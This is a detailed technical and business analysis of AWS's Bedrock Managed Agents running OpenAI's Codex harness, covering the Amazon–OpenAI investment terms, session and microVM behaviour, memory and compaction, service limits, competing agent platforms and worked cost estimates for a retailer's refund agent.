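AWS and OpenAI continued with the product after the legal reason for it had gone, and they have since widened the preview. This suggests that they saw it as more than a way around Microsoft's contract. The evidence is modest, because the product was ready to launch when the contract changed, and the plain models reached general availability first. Altman hoped people would look back a year later and consider the new product more important than finally getting OpenAI's models through AWS. The growth figure OpenAI published in December was for the models.

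### Amazon's investment and the conditions attached to it

The partnership announcement gave Amazon's investment as $50 billion, of which $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a form that US companies use to disclose major events to investors, sets out the terms more precisely. An Amazon subsidiary agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock on 31 March, subject to closing conditions. It could buy the other $35 billion at any time, but had to buy whatever remained if OpenAI either met specified milestones or listed its shares in the United States, again subject to conditions. The commitment would expire if Amazon had not invested the full amount by the end of 2028.

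The companies removed the milestones from the public version. Some reporters guessed that the milestones involved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across most tasks. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," according to GeekWire.

Alongside the investment, Amazon and OpenAI signed a joint collaboration agreement under which AWS would offer services using OpenAI's models. GeekWire found in the filings that the $35 billion commitment would end if the collaboration agreement did. The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell what would allow either company to end it.

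Amazon has since paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's first-quarter report, which confirms the first $15 billion. Amazon paid another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the quarter ended, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese summary of the report Amazon filed on 31 July. Lee's *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (2026) puts the resulting stake at about 5%.

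OpenAI had neither met the milestones nor gone public at that point. The Financial Times reported that Amazon chose to pay anyway, but only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract, according to 张's Chinese article *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. This timing makes sense because, before the amendment, a lawsuit could have stopped some of the services Amazon was investing to obtain.

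The full payment also weakened the link that GeekWire found. In March, OpenAI risked losing $35 billion if the collaboration ended. Now that OpenAI has the money, that clause no longer gives it a reason to continue the collaboration. Amazon's 5% stake in OpenAI still gives it a reason to want OpenAI to do well, but the stake does not oblige AWS to keep any particular product running. A customer planning to depend on Bedrock Managed Agents for years should look for assurances in its own contract with AWS.

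### Two gigawatts of Trainium

OpenAI also agreed to pay Amazon more for cloud computing, expanding its existing $38 billion AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years. It committed to using about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Data centre capacity is often measured by electrical power, and 2 gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. In February, OpenAI said this capacity would support the Stateful Runtime Environment, Frontier and other advanced workloads. It would use Trainium3 chips and their successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027.

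The 8-K's main text mentions a commercial arrangement for cloud services but gives no chip figures. The 2-gigawatt figure appears in the partnership announcement and in Amazon's first-quarter results, where Amazon added that the capacity "begins ramping in 2027". The agent service has therefore run on other capacity during its preview. Garman said in April that it would use a mixture of Trainium and GPUs, the more common type of AI chip, with the Trainium share growing over time. Amazon designed Trainium as a lower-cost alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, so a larger Trainium share could eventually make the service cheaper to run, though the published terms include no commitment to pass any saving on to customers.

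### Is the service exclusive to AWS?

In the April interview, Altman said, "we're doing this exclusively with Amazon." The interviewer asked whether this was only because the product used Amazon's interfaces, or whether OpenAI would offer any managed agent service only through AWS. Altman replied vaguely that "spiritually" the companies wanted it to be a joint effort. Stratechery also asked Garman whether AWS would offer a similar service for other developers' models. Garman said AWS was focused on OpenAI "right now" and that "the fullness of time is a long time."

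Altman's answer does not establish the position in December. Microsoft's agreement has allowed OpenAI to sell any of its products on any cloud since 27 April, so it no longer prevents a similar service on Azure or Google Cloud, but the unpublished collaboration agreement with Amazon might. The only exclusive right that the companies spelled out in February made AWS the sole outside cloud distributor of Frontier, and it does not automatically extend to Bedrock Managed Agents.

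Any exclusivity also appears to be limited to the joint product, because OpenAI has its own Agents API. Amazon also funds Anthropic, which sells a competing product, Claude Managed Agents. According to 张, Amazon had committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic by August and had paid $18 billion of it. A company that might later leave AWS would need to know whether it could move its agents to another OpenAI service and what it would have to rebuild.

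## How the service carries a task from start to finish

AWS does not appear to have published a user guide for Bedrock Managed Agents. On its product page, AWS names the main parts of the service but doesn't explain where it keeps an agent's history, how long an agent can run or what happens to its files. Two related products help fill these gaps. OpenAI's Agents API runs the same Codex harness on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and has been open to all developers since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). It is the better guide to sessions and history. For the machines that run an agent's code, AgentCore Runtime is more useful, because AgentCore is the default computing environment for Bedrock Managed Agents. Applying facts about either product to Bedrock Managed Agents is still an inference, since AWS may have set up that service differently.

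### The parts and who made them

| Part | Who provides it | What it does in the refund job |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI | Reads the prompt and answers with text or a tool request |
| Model inference | AWS, through Bedrock | Runs the model on a mixture of Trainium chips and GPUs |
| Codex harness | OpenAI built it and AWS runs it | Builds each prompt, passes on tool requests and manages the history |
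| Compute | AWS, through AgentCore | Gives the agent an isolated machine for code and files |
| Application and business tools | The customer | Send in the complaints, look up orders and issue refunds |

AgentCore gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor capacity, memory and file system. Agents need this separation because they run code that a model has just written and nobody has reviewed. If one of the shop's sessions handles broken kettles and another checks suppliers' invoices, a faulty script in the kettle session can't delete the invoices. When a session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory, according to the *microVMs* page of the AgentCore documentation. Those details describe AgentCore Runtime, but in April Gallitelli listed microVM isolation for Bedrock Managed Agents too.

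The isolation covers only the machine. Both sessions may have tools that reach the same order database, and a microVM does not stop one session from changing a record that the other relies on.

It is less clear where the Codex harness runs. In the Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness separately from what it calls the environment, where an agent executes commands and works with files. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, an agent that needs neither can work without an environment. On AgentCore Runtime, by contrast, the customer's own agent loop runs inside the microVM. Gallitelli's April diagram of Bedrock Managed Agents shows the harness outside the microVM, connected to both AgentCore's compute and Bedrock's inference, but AWS has not confirmed this. If the harness instead runs inside the microVM, the loop stops whenever the microVM does, and AWS needs another component to restart the loop.

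### Monday afternoon

In the example of the twelve broken kettles, the shop's application sends the customers' complaints to the agent at 4 p.m. on Monday. In the Agents API, this message creates a session, and the application saves the session's identifier so it can return to the same work later. The message also starts a turn, which is OpenAI's term for one cycle of work within a session. Bedrock Managed Agents probably has equivalents of both, since it uses the same harness.

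In April, Gallitelli expected the service to receive requests through OpenAI-compatible APIs at the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, but listed the exact programming interface as unconfirmed.

A new session in the Agents API copies the agent's settings, so later edits to the saved agent affect only sessions started afterward. According to OpenAI's configuration guide, a developer can change an existing session's model or reasoning effort, but not its instructions or tools. If Bedrock Managed Agents works the same way and a shop tightens its refund instructions on Monday night, the kettle agent's existing session will still use the old ones on Tuesday.

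The harness now assembles the first prompt, about 4,000 tokens long, and sends it to Bedrock. AWS has confirmed that all of the service's inference takes place there. The `bedrock-mantle` endpoint is named after Project Mantle, the system AWS introduced in December 2025 to spread the serving of large models over many machines. If the managed service uses that endpoint, its prompts probably go through Project Mantle too. The model doesn't run in the agent's microVM, which is far too small for it.

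The model answers with a request to look up the first order. What happens next depends on the kind of tool. The Agents API has three routes:

- The harness runs shell commands and code in the session's environment. The agent would create its damage spreadsheet this way.
- The harness calls a remote MCP server directly. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and the shop could offer its order search through it.
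- For a function tool, the harness passes the request to the shop's application, which runs the function and returns the result. This suits refunds, because the payment credentials can stay in the shop's own software.

Gallitelli describes AgentCore's own harness, which AWS built separately from Codex, as offering the same three routes. Since two related products offer them, Bedrock Managed Agents very likely supports them in some form, although Gallitelli still listed its tools as "TBD" in April. The choice of route affects reliability because a function tool works only while the shop's application is running. If the application isn't running, an agent in the Agents API can be left waiting for a result.

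When the order record comes back, the harness saves the request and the result in the session's history, then calls the model again with the longer prompt. The loop repeats for the other eleven orders and the refund policy. In step 14 the agent writes the spreadsheet in its microVM, and in step 15 it asks the manager to approve the refunds.

Staff can intervene while the loop is running. If one of them writes "leave out the customer who phoned this morning" during the eighth lookup, the Agents API treats the message as steering and delivers it to the agent during its current turn. If the agent had already stopped, the message would start a new turn. AWS advertises "reliable steering of long-running tasks" for Bedrock Managed Agents, which suggests similar behaviour, but it doesn't describe the mechanism.

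### Monday night and Tuesday morning

By 4:20 p.m. the agent has done all it can without the manager, who has gone home. The agent can end its turn with the question, and the manager's answer will start a new turn. Or the shop can make the approval a function tool, which keeps the turn open until the application returns a decision. A function tool ties the decision to a specific request, which is useful for audits, but the turn then depends on a call that stays open all night. Ending the turn is simpler for a wait this long.

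The microVM won't last until morning if Bedrock Managed Agents uses AgentCore Runtime's documented limits. AgentCore ends a session's microVM after 15 minutes without activity, so this one would shut down at about 4:35 p.m. Its running programs would be lost, along with anything the agent saved only on its local disk.

The manager approves the refunds at 9:10 on Tuesday, and the shop's application sends the approval to the same session. When AgentCore receives a session identifier whose microVM has ended, it creates a new microVM under that identifier. The application therefore can't tell from the identifier alone that the microVM has changed.

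The newer version of AgentCore Runtime starts each microVM from a snapshot, which AWS takes when a developer deploys the agent so that new machines start faster. A microVM restored from that snapshot on Tuesday contains the prepared software but not Monday's spreadsheet.

The conversation survives because the harness stores it outside the environment. In the Agents API, a session can outlive its environment, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*. The harness loads the complaints, the order records and its own earlier requests, adds the manager's answer, and sends the model a prompt of about 26,500 tokens. Bedrock Managed Agents must do something similar to "continue through long-running assignments", as AWS promises.

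At this point the history may not match what is on the machine. The history shows that the model saved a damage spreadsheet, but the new microVM may not contain one. The agent can rebuild this spreadsheet because all twelve order records are in the prompt. It would take much longer to replace a file made from data that was never in the prompt, such as a report on 400 photographs of damaged boxes.

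In the Stratechery interview, Altman said OpenAI first ran Codex in the cloud but found it easier to run locally, because a developer's computer already had the right files, data and settings. Those files also remain on the computer overnight, so a developer who knows Codex from a laptop may overlook this problem and expect the managed service to keep files too.

Once the approval is in its prompt, the agent issues the refunds and sends the emails in steps 16 to 39. Its 40th response is the report for the staff.

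### What survives a new microVM

An agent keeps at least five kinds of state, which people often lump together as "memory", and they persist in different places. In this table, the entries for context and history are inferences from the Agents API, and those for files and long-term memory are inferences from AgentCore.

| State | In the refund job | After a new microVM | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
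| Current context | The 26,500 tokens that the model reads on Tuesday morning | The harness rebuilds it from the history | A shorter version replaces the older parts |
| Session history | Every message, tool request and result | Survives | The saved record probably survives, but the model no longer reads all of it |
| Long-term memory | "This delivery company often damages kettles" | Survives in a separate store | Unaffected, if the agent saved the fact beforehand |
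| Files | The damage spreadsheet | Gone, unless it is on persistent storage | Unaffected, but the model may lose track of the file's name or purpose |
| Outside systems | Refunds recorded by the payment service | Unaffected | Unaffected, but the shorter version may misreport what the agent did |

The harness builds the current context, which is what the model can use at a given moment, from a larger record called the history. In the Agents API, the history consists of saved items, which the shop's application can also retrieve to check what the agent did. Live progress messages are separate, and OpenAI does not resend them if the connection drops.

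Long-term memory carries facts from one session to another. The Agents API's sessions don't do this by themselves, because each has its own conversation and files. A new session about a second broken pallet would start with no record of the first. But AWS advertises "persistent memory" for Bedrock Managed Agents, so the managed service may add something that the Codex harness lacks in OpenAI's version. If so, the addition is probably AgentCore Memory, which AWS recommends to AgentCore Runtime customers for context that has to outlast a microVM. AWS has not confirmed that the managed service uses it, or said what an agent would save there without specific instructions.

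The evidence on whether files persist is mixed. On AgentCore Runtime, local files disappear with the microVM unless the developer has set up storage for them. OpenAI tells Agents API customers who provide their own machines that a replacement machine does not get the old files back, even if it has the same environment identifier. In the hosted version of the Agents API, OpenAI keeps the sandbox (the isolated machine) alive between turns by sending it regular signals, so a spreadsheet created on Monday might still be there on Tuesday. OpenAI also publishes permanent copies of the files in one output folder when a turn ends, and the customer can download them after the sandbox is gone.

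In AWS's other managed harness, agents can keep files and memories even after AWS replaces an expired microVM, according to AWS's *AgentCore harness*. Customers can also attach S3 Files or EFS, two AWS storage services, to share data between sessions. Bedrock Managed Agents uses the same compute and could easily offer both features, but it may not keep files by default. Until AWS documents the behaviour, the shop should have its agent copy anything valuable to storage outside the microVM before it asks the manager.

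Outside systems keep their records whatever happens to the agent's machine. But the agent's prompt still holds Monday's copy of the orders, so the agent should look them up again before issuing refunds.

### What compaction can lose

The Agents API automatically compacts earlier context when a session approaches its context limit. OpenAI describes this as "preserving information the agent needs to continue", but this can't be guaranteed because compaction happens before anyone knows what the rest of the task will require.

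Suppose the manager answered on Tuesday, "Yes to all twelve, but check with me first if anyone paid with a gift card." A shortened history might reduce this to "The manager approved twelve refunds." That summary is accurate, but an agent relying on it could refund a gift card payment without asking. Exact amounts, failed attempts and the reasons for an earlier decision can also be lost because they can seem unimportant at the time. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of what compaction discards, and AWS has published nothing about compaction in Bedrock Managed Agents.

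The refund job would probably never reach that stage, because its final prompt contains 62,500 tokens, about 6% of GPT-6 Astra's context window on Bedrock. Large tool results fill the window faster. An agent that reads a 20,000-token document at each step would fill it in a little over 50 steps.

One common defence is to have the agent write important facts to a notes file, which compaction doesn't touch. But the file may be lost when the microVM ends, even though the session history survives. During a long job, the harness might compact the manager's condition on Tuesday afternoon and the microVM might end that evening. The agent may then have neither the original wording in its context nor the notes. The wording may still be in the saved items, but the agent won't necessarily know to look for it. The shop can avoid this by recording approvals and their conditions in its own database, where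 the refund tool can check them.

### What else the harness adds

OpenAI and AWS both promote the Codex harness as a reason to buy their services. Amazon's launch text credits it with "faster execution, sharper reasoning, and reliable steering" but gives no measurements. The documentation for OpenAI's Agents API describes more of what the harness does. According to the AWS product page, Bedrock Managed Agents also preserves context, handles skills, and coordinates tools and specialised agents. It may also have tool search and programmatic tool calling, two features for handling many tools, but this is inferred from the Agents API.

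Tool search loads a tool's definition only when the agent needs it. Suppose the shop connects business software with 200 tools, each with a 150-token definition. Without tool search, the definitions add 30,000 tokens to every prompt, or 1.2 million over 40 requests, which nearly doubles the job's total input. According to OpenAI, tool search also preserves the prompt cache, which changing the tools would normally break.

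With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools. Instead of requesting twelve order records one at a time, the program could look up all twelve in a loop and return only the order number, price and payment method for each. The lookups would add perhaps 500 tokens to the context instead of 18,000, and take one model response instead of twelve. However, the model receives only what the program returns. If an order record contained the note "already refunded by phone" and the program left out the notes field, the model would not receive that note.

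Subagents are additional agents to which the main agent delegates parts of a job. Each has its own context, and the main agent combines their results. In the Agents API, the developer switches this feature on and sets the maximum number that can run at once. Besides saving time, it can reduce the amount of repeated history. If four subagents divided the refund job's 40 steps equally, with the same instructions and the same amount of text per step, their total input would be:

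4 × (10 × 4,000 + 1,500 × 45) = 430,000 tokens

That is about a third of the 1,330,000 tokens for a single agent. The main agent's own requests would add to it, and prompt caching would narrow the difference in cost. Because their contexts are separate, one subagent also doesn't see what another has just done. Four subagents could safely research different complaints in parallel, but the shop would do better to leave the refunds to the main agent, which can keep a running total.

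OpenAI's announcement includes a testimonial from Jack Weissenberger, the technology chief of Ciridae. He reports that the company's evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API, and that subagents cut its response times to a quarter of what they had been. However, OpenAI selected the testimonial, and Ciridae compared the API only with its own earlier system. Weissenberger doesn't describe the evaluation or say whether the model changed too.

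A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of job. The shop might write one for damaged deliveries that lists which photographs to request and which courier to notify. The agent uses the skill when a job needs it, so the shop doesn't have to put every procedure in the main instructions. In the Agents API, skills are files in the agent's environment and have to be reinstalled when the machine is replaced. AWS says its runtime handles skills, so customers of Bedrock Managed Agents probably won't have to reinstall them themselves.

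OpenAI's developer overview page, *Agents API*, also lists resuming a session where it left off among the harness's functions. The Codex harness is open source, so developers can read the code behind much of this. AWS has not said which version it runs or what it has changed, so the public code is good evidence of the general design but weaker evidence of any particular detail.

### Why Altman no longer separates the model from the harness

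Altman said in April that he no longer thinks of the harness and the model as "entirely separable", partly because OpenAI adapts them to each other during development. Functions also tend to move from the harness into the model. For example, OpenAI did not at first plan to build tool calling deeply into training, but did so increasingly as it became central to how people used the models. Instructions that once had to be in the system prompt, the standing text at the start of every prompt, also became unnecessary as the models improved. Altman expects the harness and the model to keep growing together.

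The model and the harness are still quite easy to separate in engineering terms. AWS's AgentCore harness runs on Strands Agents, an open-source framework from AWS, and works with models from OpenAI, Google and others. A customer can switch providers mid-session and keep the conversation. Altman also distinguished the two when the interviewer asked why GPT-5.5 needed fewer tokens than its predecessor, saying it was "mostly model" and "a little bit harness".

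The more plausible version of the claim is that an OpenAI model may perform better in the harness that OpenAI developed alongside it. Gallitelli thought this likely but said outsiders could not measure it during the limited preview. An AWS customer could now test it by running the same OpenAI model on the same tasks in both harnesses, provided both services offer that model. The result would matter commercially because Altman's view gives customers a reason to buy the harness from the company that makes the model. Altman acknowledged OpenAI's commercial interest in the interview.

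If the claim is right, a model upgrade may also come with changes to the harness. A team whose agent behaves differently afterwards may then be unable to tell whether the model or the harness caused the change.

### Limits on time, size and storage

AWS's product page for Bedrock Managed Agents gives no numerical limits. The limits below come from related products, except for the context window, which is a limit of the model.

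| Limit | Value | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one microVM | 8 hours | AgentCore Runtime |
| Inactivity before the microVM ends | 15 minutes | AgentCore Runtime |
| Wait for a machine to connect when new input arrives | 5 minutes | Agents API, on the customer's own machines |
| Time without activity or keep-alive signals before OpenAI may delete a sandbox | 1 hour | Agents API, in OpenAI's sandbox |
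| Size of the agent's machine | From 1 virtual processor and 1 GB of memory to 4 processors and 16 GB | Agents API, in OpenAI's sandbox |
| Size of one request | 4 MiB | Agents API |
| Combined size of instructions and tool configuration | 4 MiB | Agents API |
| Context window | 1,050,000 tokens | GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock |

The AgentCore limits are the most likely to carry over, because they come from the compute that Bedrock Managed Agents uses by default. They apply to the machine, and a task can last longer than the machine it runs on. OpenAI says the Agents API's infrastructure can keep agents running for days, and AWS's other harness already continues work after a microVM is replaced.

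The 15-minute idle limit will probably affect more customers than the 8-hour limit. An agent that works for 20 minutes every morning for two weeks would need 14 microVMs for less than five hours of computing time, while a nine-hour job with no pauses would need only two. Background work counts as activity on AgentCore Runtime, so a two-hour data export would not trigger the idle limit as long as the agent's software correctly reports that it is still busy.

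The 4 MiB request limit allows about a million tokens of English text, at roughly four bytes per token, so a message near the limit would fill almost the entire context window. Files that the customer uploads to the environment have separate limits. A shop with a large order export is therefore better off uploading it as a file and letting the agent search it with code.

Storage and concurrency are the largest gaps in the documentation. Neither the product page nor AgentCore's page on microVMs gives a disk allowance or a maximum number of simultaneous sessions. Amazon's launch text mentions customers scaling to "hundreds of thousands of agents", but this is an ambition for the service rather than a quota for new customers. OpenAI's code examples for the Agents API allow three or four subagents at once, a number the developer sets. A retailer that expects 5,000 complaints on the Monday after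 Christmas should ask AWS how many sessions its account can run at once and what happens to requests above that limit.

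## Choosing a way to run the agent and estimating its cost

The kettle shop has four alternatives to Bedrock Managed Agents for running its refund agent. It could use AWS's AgentCore harness, write its own loop and host it on AgentCore Runtime, use OpenAI's Agents API, or use Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which entered preview at the start of December. None of the four adds a fee for running the agent loop, so the shop would pay mostly for model tokens and computing time. Those two costs also give a reasonable estimate for Bedrock Managed Agents, whose price AWS has not published.

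### Five ways to run the refund agent

| Option | Who runs the loop | Models | Where data and compute sit | Status in December 2026 | Fee for the service itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Managed Agents | AWS, with OpenAI's Codex harness | OpenAI's | AWS | Public preview | Not published |
| AgentCore harness | AWS, with its own Strands Agents framework | Any on Bedrock, plus OpenAI, Gemini and others | Agent and memory on AWS, prompts with whichever company serves the model | Generally available | None |
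| Own loop on AgentCore Runtime | The customer | Any | Agent on AWS, stored state wherever the customer puts it | Generally available | None |
| OpenAI's Agents API | OpenAI, with the Codex harness | OpenAI's | History with OpenAI, files and code in a sandbox the customer chooses | Public beta | None |
| Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock | AWS, with Anthropic's harness | Claude | AWS, with tools and code in the customer's own account | Preview | None |

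Bedrock Managed Agents is the only option that combines the Codex harness with AWS's permissions and keeps both the runtime and the model's answers inside AWS. In its roundup of 5 October, AWS wrote that it had announced the public preview the week before, and that the product is "built on a customized version of OpenAI's Agents API". OpenAI's documentation is therefore a better guide to the service than it would be if the service and OpenAI's API shared only the harness.

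OpenAI's own version is easier to learn about and works with more kinds of compute, including OpenAI's sandbox, the customer's own machines and those of partners such as Cloudflare, Modal and Vercel. Its main drawback is data control. OpenAI offers data residency for the Agents API only in the United States and does not support Zero Data Retention, under which it wouldn't store a customer's data. Both limits apply even if the sandbox runs on the customer's own machines, because OpenAI still keeps the session. They probably rule out OpenAI's version for a German hospital.

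The AgentCore harness became generally available in June. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness is now generally available* describes two main API calls, one to define an agent and one to run it. A customer can choose a different model for any call, so the shop could have an expensive model plan the refunds and a cheap one write the emails. Every change to the agent creates a numbered version, and the customer decides which version live traffic uses. If new refund instructions cause problems, the shop can go back to the old ones without redeploying.

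A custom loop makes sense for a team that already has a working agent in a framework such as LangGraph, or that needs steps to run in a fixed order. In April, Gallitelli considered AgentCore Runtime the right choice for fixed workflows because the model always chooses the next step in the harness. That reason is weaker now that Step Functions, AWS's workflow service, can call the harness as a single step. The shop could write the lookup, the approval and the payment as an ordinary workflow and leave only the unusual complaints to an agent.

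AgentCore Runtime can also host sessions of up to 14 days on ordinary cloud servers, which AWS calls instances. InfoQ (2026), citing the company Enkompass, recommends instances for agents that run continuously for more than eight hours, need graphics processors or a lot of memory, or work closely with other agents on one machine. MicroVMs remain the default for short jobs.

Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock is the closest equivalent to the OpenAI product. Garman had left open the possibility of such a service in April, and seven months later Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) announced one, which AWS operates using Anthropic's harness. According to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of AWS's notice, the service is available in 14 regions, uses IAM for permissions and records activity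 in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. Customers pay only for the Claude models and AWS resources they use.

The same harness is also available through a separate platform with a similar name. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes this platform, which is generally available, includes Claude Managed Agents, and uses AWS sign-in and billing. Anthropic says that AWS is the data processor on Bedrock, which implies that it is not on the Claude Platform. A company whose lawyers have approved AWS but not Anthropic should check which of the two it is buying.

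### A decision order

Gallitelli's decision chart from April starts with general availability, which only AgentCore Runtime had at the time. General availability is still the best criterion to start with, because it rules out three of the five options.

1. Does the service have to be generally available? If so, use the AgentCore harness or a custom loop on AgentCore Runtime.
2. Which models does the agent need? For Claude, consider Claude Managed Agents. If the team expects to switch between developers, the AgentCore harness is the simplest choice. Bedrock Managed Agents and the Agents API only make sense for a team content with OpenAI's models.
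3. Does the developer need to control the order of the steps? A custom loop gives full control. Step Functions with the AgentCore harness may be enough if only part of the job is fixed.
4. Does the agent have to work under existing AWS permissions, logs and contracts? If it does, and the earlier answers still allow a preview and OpenAI's models, Bedrock Managed Agents fits best. Otherwise the Agents API offers the same harness with better documentation.

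AWS controls don't determine where the model runs. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, customers can keep requests to that model within a single region only in Oregon. From Frankfurt, Paris or Tokyo, they can reach it only through global routing, which may process a request anywhere in the world. A European company could therefore answer yes to the fourth question and still be unable to use OpenAI's strongest general model on Bedrock.

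The kettle shop's agent pays out real money, so the shop probably shouldn't use Bedrock Managed Agents for live refunds while the service is in preview. It could run those on the AgentCore harness with an OpenAI model, and test Bedrock Managed Agents on copies of old complaints with a refund tool that doesn't pay anyone. If the Codex harness resolves clearly more of those complaints, the shop has a reason to move when AWS makes the service generally available. Using a preview is much less risky for an internal agent that only drafts reports, so the shop could start that one on Bedrock Managed Agents right away.

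### How hard it would be to leave

A stateless call is fairly easy to move to another provider. The developer changes the address, the credentials and the model's name, then adjusts the prompt until it works with the new model. A managed agent is harder to move because it also has stored sessions, memories and permissions written for AWS, and its harness was developed alongside one company's models. AInauten's *ICYMI* (2026), a roundup of AWS's August releases for AI developers, complains that each new agent feature "pulls you deeper into the AWS stack" and makes a later move expensive.

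The Codex harness is open source, so if AWS closed the service, a company could run the public code on its own machines and get much the same agent loop. It would still have to build session storage, recovery and isolated machines, and AWS's customised version may behave differently from the public one. OpenAI offers the code for developers to "inspect and learn from", which does not guarantee that a hosted agent can move to it unchanged.

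The AgentCore harness and AgentCore Runtime accept models from almost any developer, but AWS's product page for Bedrock Managed Agents mentions only OpenAI's models. Switching to the AgentCore harness would let the shop leave OpenAI and stay on AWS. Switching to the Agents API would let it leave AWS and stay with OpenAI, and may be easier because the Agents API and Bedrock Managed Agents share a base. Leaving both companies would mean rebuilding most of what a managed service provides.

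How much work that is depends on what the agent has accumulated:

| What the shop has | How well it moves |
|---|---|
| Instructions and skills | Easily, since they are text and scripts, though a different model may need different wording |
| Tools offered through MCP | Well, because other harnesses support the same standard |
| Files | Easily, if the agent has saved them to the shop's own storage |
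| Session history | The readable messages and tool results can move if the service lets customers retrieve them, as the Agents API does. Another developer's model can't use OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items |
| Long-term memory | The AgentCore harness keeps it in a resource the customer owns and can query. AWS has not described the arrangement for Bedrock Managed Agents |
| IAM roles and audit settings | Not outside AWS, where the shop would have to write new ones |
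| Orders, approvals and refund records | Unaffected, if they were always in the shop's own database |

The AgentCore harness is the easiest managed option to move away from. One command exports an agent as Strands code that keeps the model, prompt, tools, memory connections and skills, and that code can run on AgentCore Runtime or elsewhere. The product page for Bedrock Managed Agents mentions no equivalent. However, deleting an agent from the AgentCore harness also deletes its managed memory by default. A team that moves away and then deletes the old agent could lose everything the agent had learned about couriers, unless it changes that setting first.

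The objection is weaker for short jobs. Because the refund job lasts only two days, the shop could start new complaints on the new service and let the old sessions finish, without transferring any. That doesn't work for an agent that has been following one supplier relationship for a year. A shop planning such an agent should have it regularly write its conclusions to the shop's own database, in plain text that another model could read.

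### Computing time for 10,000 sessions a day

Suppose a larger retailer runs 10,000 sessions a day. Each lasts five minutes on a machine with two virtual processors (vCPUs) and 4 GB of memory, and the processors are busy 40% of the time. The rest is waiting for the model or a tool. The sessions add up to 833 hours a day, which gives:

- processor time: 833.3 × 2 × 0.4 = 666.7 vCPU-hours
- memory: 833.3 × 4 = 3,333 GB-hours

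When the AgentCore harness became generally available in June, AWS charged $0.0895 per vCPU-hour and $0.00945 per GB-hour for AgentCore Runtime. At those rates the retailer would pay $59.67 a day for processors and $31.50 for memory, or about $91 in total.

Gallitelli's estimate for the same workload is about $73 because it applies the 40% to memory as well. This conflicts with AWS's billing rules, because AWS charges for memory even while an agent waits. In an example from *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, a customer support agent runs for ten minutes and spends nine of them waiting. AWS charges for one minute of processor time but ten minutes of memory, and memory makes up about two-thirds of the compute cost.

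The June rates are also out of date for this purpose. AWS now lists them only for two AgentCore tools, a browser and a code interpreter. The second version of AgentCore Runtime costs more, and the price depends on whether the machine has an Arm or an x86 processor:

| Rates | Processors | Memory | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $59.67 | $31.50 | $91.17 |
| Current, Arm | $85.07 | $56.33 | $141.40 |
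| Current, x86 | $100.33 | $66.33 | $166.67 |
| Current, Arm, all within a committed baseline | $66.47 | $44.00 | $110.47 |

The increase may be smaller in practice, because the new version stops charging for memory that has been idle for 120 seconds. An agent that needs 4 GB only while it processes a large file would cost less than the table shows. The last row applies only to a retailer that commits to a steady level of use, which is difficult if most complaints arrive on Mondays.

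The idle time after a session's work is finished can cost more than the work itself. AWS charges until the microVM shuts down, including the 15-minute idle period. If nobody ends the sessions sooner and each keeps its 4 GB, the idle time adds $169 a day on Arm. If AWS reclaims nearly all the memory after two minutes, the idle time adds about $27 a day. A developer on AgentCore Runtime should therefore end each session as soon as the work is finished.

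Instances are much cheaper than microVMs for constantly busy agents. AWS gives the example of a server with eight Arm processors and 16 GB of memory, which costs about $0.32 an hour ($0.289 plus a 12% management fee). The same resources in a microVM would cost $1.29 if fully used for an hour. The microVM is the better deal when an agent needs few resources most of the time and nobody can predict when it will need more.

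All these prices are for AgentCore Runtime. AWS's price page has no entry for Bedrock Managed Agents. The service uses AgentCore compute by default, but AWS could charge for it differently. The bill could also be lower if the service lets an agent run without a machine, as the Agents API does, because an agent that only looks up orders might then use almost no compute.

Most AgentCore extras add little to the total cost. Gateway, the component that connects agents to tools, costs $0.15 a day for three tool calls per session, and checking each call against the customer's access rules adds another $0.75 a day. Web search is the exception, at $7 per 1,000 queries after the first 5,000 each month. One search per session adds nearly $70 a day, about half the cost of compute.

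### Adding the model

Gallitelli's example assumes about 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per session. That is enough for one question and answer, but an agent that works for five minutes calls the model several times and resends its history each time. AWS's customer support example has ten such calls. With the refund agent's 4,000 tokens of instructions and 1,500 tokens per step, ten calls use 107,500 input tokens, all but 17,500 of which are repeats. At 300 tokens per response, the output is 3,000 tokens.

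On GPT-6 Astra, AWS charges $11 per million input tokens and $55 per million output tokens if requests stay in one region or geographic area. Writing to the cache costs $13.75 and reading from it $1.10. One session with caching then costs:

17,500 × $13.75/1,000,000 + 90,000 × $1.10/1,000,000 + 3,000 × $55/1,000,000 = $0.505

For 10,000 sessions that is $5,046 a day. Other OpenAI models cost far less:

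| Model on Bedrock | Input and output per million tokens | Without caching, per day | With caching, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $11 and $55 | $13,475 | $5,046 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 and $20 | $4,900 | $1,835 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.22 and $1.32 | $276 | $108 |

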